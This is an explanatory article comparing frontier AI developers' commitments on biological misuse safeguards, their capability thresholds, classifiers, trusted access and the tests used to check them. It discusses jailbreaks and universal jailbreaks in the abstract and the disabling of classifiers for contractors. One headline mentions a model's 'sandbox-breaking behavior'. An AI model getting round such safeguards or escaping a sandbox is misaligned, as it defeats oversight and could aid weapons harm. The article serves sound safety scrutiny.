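# Safeguards against biological misuse of frontier AI: what developers commit to and how effectiveness is checked

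## What biological misuse safeguards are and what they are meant to prevent

Biological misuse safeguards are measures that developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, use to try to stop people from getting the models' help in making a biological weapon. Some change the model itself, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are applied outside the model, such as filters that check questions and answers, rules about who may use which version, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of frontier developers, limits the subject to severe, large-scale harm such as the making and use of a bioweapon.

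Much of the biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon stays in AI models, so safeguards have to control who can get it out. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, says in The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into antidotes and vaccines. Removing this "dual-use" knowledge from the training data makes a model less useful for medicine, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that the model may still piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material.

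### The novice and the expert team

Developers worry about two kinds of people. The first has basic training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and wants to make or obtain a known biological agent. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model that could significantly help such a person crosses CB-1, the lower of two chemical and biological thresholds. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) ties OpenAI's counterpart, the "High" level, to meaningful help for novices with basic relevant training.

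The other concern is a well-funded team of skilled scientists that wants to build a new weapon. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Such a team can already run a laboratory, but it lacks one of the few hundred or so specialists who could take the project from design to use. A model that could substitute for that specialist would cross Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2. OpenAI calls its higher level "Critical".

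Real groups will not always fit either description. Several biosecurity specialists The Irish Times consulted mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people by releasing sarin on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995. It was an organised group, but it used a known agent (and a chemical one), which puts it somewhere between the two.

A safeguard can work against one of these people and do little about the other. In 2025 OpenAI said it trained its models to give the general public high-level insights that an expert could use, while withholding the detail a novice would need. This rule mainly restricts novices, because someone who already knows the bench work loses little when the model leaves out the steps. A rule against the expert team has to cover questions that look like ordinary advanced research, so it will also stop more ordinary researchers. The broadcaster WDBO reported in September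 2026 that Anthropic described the safeguards on its 2025 models as directed mostly at novices recreating known weapons. The company believed those models fell well short of helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it no longer thinks the evidence is certain for its current models.

### The working vocabulary

To illustrate the terms with a harmless example, suppose a company sells schools a chatbot whose one absolute rule is never to give pupils the answers to the final history exam.

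A *safety framework* is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a company whose chatbot is too weak to pass a school exam could publish a policy that if a future version can pass, the company will add stronger protections before any pupil gets access. The threshold in this example is the exam's pass mark. Anthropic describes its own framework in the same if-then form, but the capability in question is helping people towards dangerous weapons.

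*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available means. If a class using a chatbot averages 70 marks and a class using a textbook and a search engine averages 60, the uplift is 10 marks, not 70. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, made the same kind of comparison in biology, asking whether novices do better with a language model than with internet-only resources. The measured uplift can depend on the baseline. For CB-2, Anthropic compares against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so new rival models don't shrink the measured uplift.

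A developer can train its model to refuse questions whose answers could help someone cause biological harm. It can also add a *classifier*, a separate model (or a probe on the main one) that scores questions and answers and can block them. Verified researchers may get access to answers that are blocked for other users. Staff can close an account if they notice suspicious behavior, such as a user trying dozens of variants of one dangerous question. The *safeguard stack* is the full set of these layers between a user and dangerous help.

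One reason to use several layers of safeguards is that together they can miss far fewer bad requests than any single layer, if their failures are unrelated. For example, suppose each of three layers misses one bad request in ten. If their misses are unrelated, about one in a thousand gets past all three. If the same trick defeats all three, the figure stays near one in ten. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining imperfect guardrails whose failures are uncorrelated. Testers have to check whether a given developer's layers meet that condition, since it can't be determined from the number of layers.

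A *jailbreak* is a way of rewording a question so that a chatbot answers it after refusing the original. A *universal jailbreak* is one that also works on most of the other questions in a test, though each study sets its own cut-off for "most". Testers care far more about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a jailbreak that works on only one question doesn't get answers to the rest.

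*Over-refusal* is the opposite failure, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless question because it overlaps with restricted material. In biology, this can substantially hinder students, doctors and researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its then leading public model by about 85% to reduce false positives. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. An evaluation that counts only refusals would miss over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would get full marks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models, therefore keeps two scores in the benchmark described in its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one for hazardous prompts refused and one for benign prompts answered.

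A *system card*, finally, is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. For the school chatbot, it would give the exam score, the share of forbidden questions that the filters caught, and whatever the company was still unsure about. Real system cards are long, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. They are also the developer's own account. Anthropic ran most of the tests in that card itself, and outside testers contributed some. Developers can also revise a card after release. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI lowered one biology score in the card for its flagship GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2% on 30 October, because the original run had used web search and the runs of the models listed beside it had not.

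### Capability, safeguards and remaining risk

Much confusion about biological misuse safeguards comes from treating an answer to one of three questions as an answer to another. The questions are what the model can do without safeguards, how well the safeguards work, and how much danger remains, given that making a weapon also takes materials, skill and a laboratory.

The late-2026 releases show the difference between a model's capabilities and its safeguards unusually clearly, because developers now sell the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with strict biology safeguards, and Mythos, with looser ones, to people and organisations it has vetted, an arrangement known as *trusted access*. OpenAI did something similar on 30 October 2026 with GPT-Rosalind-6, a model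 for biology and drug development that uses the weights of GPT-6 Astra with no further training. Infobae reports that Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on a test of biological risk knowledge, and Rosalind refused 9.4%. Astra answered 63.3% correctly and Rosalind 78.3%.

Rosalind has the same knowledge but scores higher in those results because it has a different limit on what it will answer. Testing a model with its safeguards on therefore understates what the weights can do. To correct for this, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. Rosalind scores 85.0% on that measure, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability.

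How well safeguards work depends on the *deployment configuration*, meaning a model together with the product, access tier and safeguards through which a given user reaches it. The same model can therefore be protected differently depending on how a user reaches it. For example, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on exchanges with its contractors for eleven months. Tests of the public product would not have revealed the lapse. Whether it did any harm depends on who those contractors were and what they asked.

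The remaining danger is the hardest of the three to measure. OpenAI calls access to laboratories and sensitive materials a barrier, though not an absolute one. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the US think tank RAND, told The Irish Times that no one can test the whole path, since the last step would be a person building a bioweapon. Researchers instead use harmless stand-in tasks in real laboratories, which are slow and costly and can produce surprising results. In one such study from 2025, the models often gave novices wrong advice, according to a SecureBio and RAND analysis summarised by Homeland Security News Wire. Lack of hands-on skill was evidently not the novices' only obstacle. That is mildly reassuring about the models of 2025 but much less so about their successors, because better models give less wrong advice.

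The remaining risk also depends on factors outside any one developer's control. New US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which Homeland Security News Wire also lists, may make materials harder to get. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that one company's safeguards may become obsolete once others train equally capable models without safeguards. There is some evidence that people attempt biological misuse. Anthropic (2026) includes it among seven kinds of activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, though such a list can include only detected attempts. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology.

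A developer's statements are easier to interpret when questions about a model's capability are kept separate from questions about its safeguards. "Our model falls short of CB-2" describes capability, and would still be true if the filters were useless. Similarly, a developer could truthfully say "We found no universal jailbreak" about the safeguards on a model that knew no biology.

### From the first frameworks to late 2026

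Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. At that point the strict safeguards were plans for models that did not yet exist. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, a wider group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and by July 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum had a framework that included measures against misuse. The Forum conceded that these documents named general techniques without specifying which suited biology. Anthropic had begun to specify its own safeguards in October 2024, when it outlined four layers of protection for future models, from access controls to rapid repair after a jailbreak.

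Anthropic and OpenAI both put their plans into force in 2025 as a precaution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it switched on its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, a package of stricter safeguards and security. It had not established that the model gave dangerous uplift, but later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds. OpenAI announced in June that it expected its coming models to reach High in biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, as the first to do so. Since then, a developer that cannot show a model is below the threshold acts as if the model were above it.

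Both the rules and the products changed quickly in 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February and has amended it several times since; version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The rewrite separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, so quotations from the policy need to specify the version. Judgements about biological risk have been steadier. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. Infobae reports that OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High but not Critical for biological and chemical risk.

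Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were out by 10 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of about 40% fewer biology blocks than in Fable 5.1 and the company's assurance that the safeguards are as robust as before. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have led to the opposite one. The complaint is fair, and it is serious for a system built on thresholds, because outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold if they do not know where it is.

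Someone judging a developer's claim about its safeguards does best to start with the current text of the commitment, then check whether the model has reached the capability that triggers it. The next step is to learn how the layers of safeguards work and how they handle plain requests, including legitimate ones. The assessor can then examine how the safeguards perform under attack, first by invited testers and then by uninvited outsiders, before turning to the routes that bypass the tested product and to what monitoring detects once the model is in use. Because nearly all of this evidence originates with the developer, the assessor also needs to know who audits the developer and what the law requires. The final step is to weigh all of this against the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent.

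## Reading the commitments in the published safety frameworks

A twenty-page safety framework can contain only a few sentences that oblige the developer to do anything. Five questions help readers find them: what triggers the safeguards, what must then be in place, how strong the evidence must be that it works, who decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and what allows the developer to do something else.

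The company with the school chatbot might promise to "add suitable protections" before pupils get any version that can pass the history exam. The trigger is clear if everyone knows the pass mark, but "suitable" leaves open both which protections the company will add and how well they have to work. The company could instead have promised a filter that stops 99 of every 100 requests for exam answers, as measured by a teacher it doesn't employ. It also doesn't say who decides, so in practice it decides for itself. If a footnote releases the company from its promise whenever a rival's chatbot gives away the answers, the least careful company sets the standard for everyone.

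Each of these gaps appears in at least one published framework. Apart from the parts that some laws now require, the frameworks are also voluntary, and a developer can rewrite its own at any time.

A developer may also make a promise in one document but not in another. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin describes Anthropic's compliance document as a weaker alternative, with no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Someone who quotes a promise from the better-known policy should check whether the legal document also contains it.

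### Anthropic's plan and its recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) centres on a table that lists two sets of measures for each dangerous capability. The first is the plan Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The second is a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this layout.

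For CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", exemptions for trusted users, red teaming, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls. Anthropic may change the specifics as long as the protections remain at least as robust.

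The industry recommendation for CB-1 is that a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not make individuals and fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either through the product or through stolen model weights. Anthropic thinks this argument will probably have to show that jailbreaks cannot get around the safeguards reliably and for long. It expects to meet this standard continuously, but does not guarantee it because attackers keep adapting.

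The gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendation for the industry is much larger for CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic plans to apply protections "at least as strong" as those for CB-1 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. But it recommends that the industry have safeguards strong enough that even a well-funded, well-staffed team would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's scale, a level meant to stop states from stealing a model.

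The CB-2 row also lacks the sentence in which Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry standard. If one of its models crossed CB-2, Anthropic could therefore keep its promise with safeguards weaker than those it recommends, though that doesn't mean it would. "Anthropic has a standard for CB-2" could refer to either column, but only the weaker column describes what Anthropic plans to do.

Anthropic does not define the "strong argument" that serves as its standard of proof. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which measures will then be enough. It also concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

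The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

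A temporary lapse in Anthropic's safeguards can be consistent with its policy if the company discloses it afterwards. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes its safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. It promises either to keep its practices in line with that description or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report.

The only promises to delay a model are in an appendix. Anthropic will delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also do so if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and it has not matched them. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model that crossed CB-2 without reaching that level would trigger neither. Anthropic also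 promises a serious effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is comparable. That promise could cover biology, but Anthropic states explicitly that it will not necessarily delay anything.

### What version 2.2 had promised

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from May 2025, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk at an acceptable level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, interpret this as implying a pause whenever the measures were not ready. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment. Calvin includes this change in a list of complaints about Anthropic that thezvi reproduces.

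The old commitment was weaker than many readers believed. In a footnote to its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. Version 2 widened this exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have argued for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund argue that this made every commitment conditional in principle, and that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its promise to pause was binding.

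Anthropic used to commit to strict safeguards by default and could relax them if rivals did less. It now commits to weaker safeguards by default and promises stronger ones only if it has a clear lead or other developers do the same. It also moved the security level meant to stop state attackers from its own requirements to its recommendations for the industry.

The thresholds also cover different weapons. Version 2.2 grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Its upper threshold, which Anthropic had added in March 2025, concerned models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and divided chemical and biological weapons into known and new ones. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy for the removal.

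In version 2.2, Anthropic had already narrowed one promise. In May 2025, the month it first switched on the stricter protections, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the people its security standard had to stop. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but it means that Anthropic's case for CB-1 depends mostly on the safeguards against jailbreaks.

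Anthropic defends the 2026 rewrite mainly by arguing that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Its second reason applies particularly to biology. The post announcing version 3.0 describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.

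The old policy also created a bad incentive, which Williams and Freund list among Anthropic's justifications. A company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if admitting it means very expensive safeguards or a pause. By the same logic, one advantage of the modest plan for CB-2 is that Anthropic now loses less by declaring that a model has reached CB-2.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They prefer openly stated limits to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, and they note that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. They still think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out even its own plan. For someone judging a model at CB-1, the practical loss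 from the rewrite is small. It would be much larger at CB-2, where Anthropic has not yet committed to the protections it considers adequate.

Anthropic can still stop voluntarily, and it added a sentence in version 3.1 to make this clear. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company later moved the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January while it worked on security and on the model's alignment with human values. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision. A delay of at least six weeks is a real disadvantage when leading US companies are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic chose both the length of the delay and the standard it had to meet, and outsiders could not have held it to either beforehand.

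### The revised threshold for novel weapons

In version 3.0, a model crossed CB-2 if it could significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make and use a weapon that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 replaced this definition on 26 May 2026. The model must now be able to substitute for a scarce specialist, but the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

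Anthropic said it changed the wording to "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision. But Anthropic's own changelog uses the word "revises", and the contents list of its August *Risk Report* (2026) uses "updated threshold".

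The new definition classifies some models differently. A model that could halve the time an expert team needs, but could not replace a specialist the team lacks, might well have crossed CB-2 under the April wording if the weapon was terrible enough. It does not cross CB-2 under the present wording. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19, crosses CB-2 now but would not have in April.

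Anthropic therefore raised the threshold for the kind of help a model must give and lowered it for the scale of harm. The first change probably matters more at present, because a model is likely to speed up experts before it can replace them. If so, the revision has on balance made CB-2 harder to reach. The new text has some merit, since "significantly help" could describe almost any useful tool, while evaluators can at least ask specialists whether a model could do their job. But a statement from April that a model falls short of CB-2 is not equivalent to one from September.

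### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026. The definitions below come from version 2, which OpenAI may since have replaced.

OpenAI classes a model as High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means that the threshold measures uplift, which OpenAI compares with a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT had not been released by then, so the help people now get from any ordinary chatbot counts towards the threshold.

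A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's CB-2 has no equivalent of the second criterion because it assumes that a human team is using the model.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, criticizes the definition of High for not specifying how many novices the model has to enable. The wording fits both a model that enables one novice in ten thousand and one that enables them all.

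Once a model reaches High capability, OpenAI must have security controls, and it must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. These safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The critic finds the suggested types of safeguard reasonable but thinks this standard is nearly meaningless, since it would be the right aim for a model at any level of danger. The phrase doesn't specify how small the remaining risk must be, or how confident OpenAI must be that the risk is that small.

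The framework does describe kinds of evidence that could support such a claim. One is the safeguards' robustness to attack, which the critic accepts. Another is how often jailbreaks turned up in earlier deployments. The critic doubts that this is good evidence of how a new model would hold up against a skilled team that keeps attacking it, and suggests that it would be useful only if something like a hundred teams had to succeed to cause the harm. I expect biology to be the clearest case where this evidence is inadequate, since a single successful team could be enough.

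Version 2 still makes one improvement on the trial version, which is to drop OpenAI's plan to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities after adding safeguards and see whether the scores fell. Safeguards usually work when a tester asks a question directly, so the scores would have fallen even if a jailbreak could easily restore them.

For Critical models, version 2 contains no standard for safeguards at all. OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified one.

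OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a committee of the board. The critic expects leadership to do what it wants and doubts that either body would stop it. This prediction is based on distrust of the company, but the framework offers little to disprove it.

Another clause says that if another developer releases a dangerous enough system, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards, provided that this does not add to the overall risk. OpenAI promises to keep its protections stronger than that developer's and to share information that supports the claim. This minimum depends on the rival's safeguards, so if the rival has none, almost any protection would meet it. The critic nonetheless approves of the clause, because a public excuse might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards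 are inadequate. Anthropic requires board approval when it relies on a similar argument, but it does not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers wrote their commitments in quite different forms. The frameworks discussed here date from 2025, and newer versions may have replaced them.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". The biology level covers a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Before making such a model generally available, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate. As with Anthropic's "strong argument", the company both writes the argument and judges it. In the February 2025 edition, Google added that its adoption of the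 measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 identifies catastrophic outcomes and then the abilities they would require. If a model would provide significant uplift towards such an outcome but not enough to bring it about, Meta promises not to release it until safeguards have reduced the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" the outcome and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta promises to stop development. That commitment is firmer than anything in Anthropic's current policy. But a model does not uniquely enable something that a rival's model already enables, so whether it meets Meta's threshold also depends on what rivals' models can do.

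xAI gave a number. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning questions on dangerous subjects that it ought to refuse. Whether this criterion still applies is something to confirm in xAI's latest text.

The 95% refusal standard is the most precise in any of the five frameworks, but it still leaves a lot open, because two very different models could be exactly at the limit. One has a 5% chance of answering a restricted question on each attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one answer in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes one half at the fourteenth attempt. The other always refuses the same 95% of questions and always answers the rest. Repeating a refused question doesn't work on this model, but if the remaining 5% all concern one stage of making a weapon, it has no protection at that stage.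 The result also depends on who chose the questions and whether the testers used jailbreaks.

The table sets the five frameworks side by side. The entries for Anthropic describe its own plan unless they mention the industry.

| Framework | What triggers safeguards | What must be in place | Standard of proof | Who decides | What allows a departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | CB-1: significant help with known weapons for people with basic training. CB-2: substituting for a scarce specialist in making a new one | CB-1: AI Safety Level 3 protections. CB-2: the same or stronger, over more uses | At least as robust as the existing protections; a "strong argument" for the industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Reporting a deviation afterwards; no promise to pause over biology |
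| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: enabling novices to create known threats. Critical: enabling experts to create new ones, or making a threat without people | High: misuse safeguards and security controls. Critical: a halt until OpenAI sets a standard | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Leadership, with internal advice and board oversight | A rival's dangerous release, if OpenAI stays more protective |
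| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Safeguards set out in a safety case | The safety case is adequate | An internal governance body | Other developers not adopting similar measures (February 2025 edition) |
| Meta (February 2025) | Significant uplift towards a catastrophe, or "uniquely" enabling one | No release until the risk is lower; a stop if Meta cannot lower it | Remaining risk at an acceptable level | Company leadership | Help that is already available elsewhere is not "unique" |
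| xAI (August 2025) | Restricted questions on dangerous subjects | Refusals and filters | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 | The company | A change to the questions or the number |

### Which broken promises an outsider could detect

Promises to meet deadlines or publish documents are the easiest to check. Anthropic must issue a Risk Report at least every six months, and readers can confirm that it published one in February 2026 and another by mid-August. It must also publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI promises to publish its test results with major releases, along with its reasons for going ahead and, for models above High, information about the safeguards. Readers can check whether the system card includes those items, although OpenAI may summarise or redact them.

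Outsiders have caught some failures this way. In its trial framework, OpenAI promised to have independent third parties audit its results and to test versions of its models specially trained for misuse. The critic of version 2 reports that OpenAI ignored both promises. Version 2 has a weaker clause on outside review, which applies when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it.

A promise about how well safeguards work is harder to check. Outsiders can attack a public product, and they sometimes succeed. But Anthropic promised classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, so a successful attack would show that it broke this promise only if the first classifiers would have stopped the attack, and outsiders would need the old system to test that. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk is even harder to check, because OpenAI can respond to any jailbreak by saying that the remaining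 risk is sufficiently small.

Only the developer can see whether the safeguards are switched on everywhere. Anthropic disclosed in its own Risk Report that its biological classifiers had not run on its contractors' exchanges for eleven months. Constantin adds that in the same report Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had given in February. These disclosures count in favour of the reports, which would be of little use if they contained only good news. But the public learns of such a lapse only if Anthropic notices it, recognises its importance and decides to publish it.

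Outsiders may be unable to check the promises that depend on competitors. To do so, they would have to know what Anthropic believed about its rivals' unreleased models and how sure it was. Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for its promises to delay are met.

In 2024, Anthropic loosened two precise commitments after failing to meet them. Reviewing its first year under the policy, it reported that its latest evaluations came three days after a three-month deadline, that some lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and that in one field they were not designed to show the sixfold safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each case. It then extended the deadline to six months so that its staff would not have to rush, and replaced the fixed margin with a general requirement because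 the science could not support a confident figure. These reasons are fair, but the new wording also made similar shortfalls harder to find.

### The argument over vagueness

Critics think the frameworks are so vague that a developer can approve almost any release without violating them. Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic's framework more mildly, objecting that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They wanted more commitments that Anthropic could keep on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. They add that if the real obstacle is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does.

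Developers reply that detail goes out of date. Anthropic argued in 2024 that a test fixed in advance may miss a new danger or signal one too early, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In 2026 it abandoned fixed lists of safeguards for future models, calling them "overly rigid". The laboratory trial that better models overtook gives this argument some support. If Anthropic had tied CB-2 to the best biology test of 2024, its models might have passed it by now without anyone learning whether they could help to make a weapon.

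In his reply to Calvin, which thezvi summarises, Amodei also points to decisions Anthropic has already made, including its very aggressive biological filtering and its delay of the Mythos model. thezvi agrees that these decisions required substantial sacrifices. They are good evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, but they do not replace a commitment about what it will do when circumstances change.

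I think developers are right not to fix in advance which experiments will decide whether a model is dangerous, because the science is uncertain. But I think they are mostly wrong not to say what result would count as failure, such as how long the safeguards must withstand a team of experts or how much uplift is too much. Uncertainty is a much weaker reason for that omission, because a developer could publish a figure and revise it openly as it learned more. The figure might still be badly chosen, such as a refusal rate that a model could meet while still answering questions on one dangerous subject, but outsiders could then point out the mistake.

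Anthropic has written a promise of this kind, with a deadline and a standard of comparison but no required technique. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, it set a goal of developing an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, after the company compared an automated system with the reward programmes it had run between April and September. However, Anthropic assessed the result itself, and it describes the Roadmap's goals as public targets and not "hard commitments", so it could have missed this one without breaking its policy.

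## Checking whether a model has reached the capability that requires safeguards

A capability threshold such as CB-1 or High describes what a person could do with a model's help. A developer can't test this directly by having a novice try to build a weapon, so it relies on indirect evidence. It can give the model written questions about laboratory work, ask experts to probe the model, or watch novices attempt harmless experiments with and without the model's help. Written questions are by far the quickest method and supply much of the evidence behind decisions to release a model.

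### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it suspects that the main obstacle for a novice is a lack of hands-on wet-lab skill, especially *tacit knowledge*, the tricks that experienced people know but rarely write down. Its four tests for the High level therefore concentrate on troubleshooting. In a typical question, the model must work out how to fix an experiment that went wrong.

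Each test has an "indicative threshold" based on how well specialists did. The last column gives OpenAI's scores adjusted for refusals.

| Test | Questions | Threshold from experts | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
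| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests, but the tacit knowledge result depends entirely on the refusals, as it does for GPT-Rosalind-6. The 80% threshold for that test is also debatable, because OpenAI bases it on the experts' most common answer to each question, which is harder to beat than the roughly 80th percentile of individual experts it uses for the other three. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) put the 80th percentile on the tacit knowledge test at 63%, which Astra would have just passed without any adjustment.

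OpenAI thinks the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished procedures may be nearly saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to distinguish a new model from an old one. It may retire both. In April 2026, SecureBio, an outside tester, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biology filters off and found that they beat every expert score on its written tests. Results on longer tasks, which require the model to use software tools, were strong but less conclusive.

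A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner would ask the right question, understand the answer and carry it out. Even a perfect explanation of why a procedure failed might not make the user any better at performing it.

A low score is more informative than a high one if the testers drew out the model's full capability. To help with this, developers often test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusals. OpenAI still describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompting or further training might improve them.

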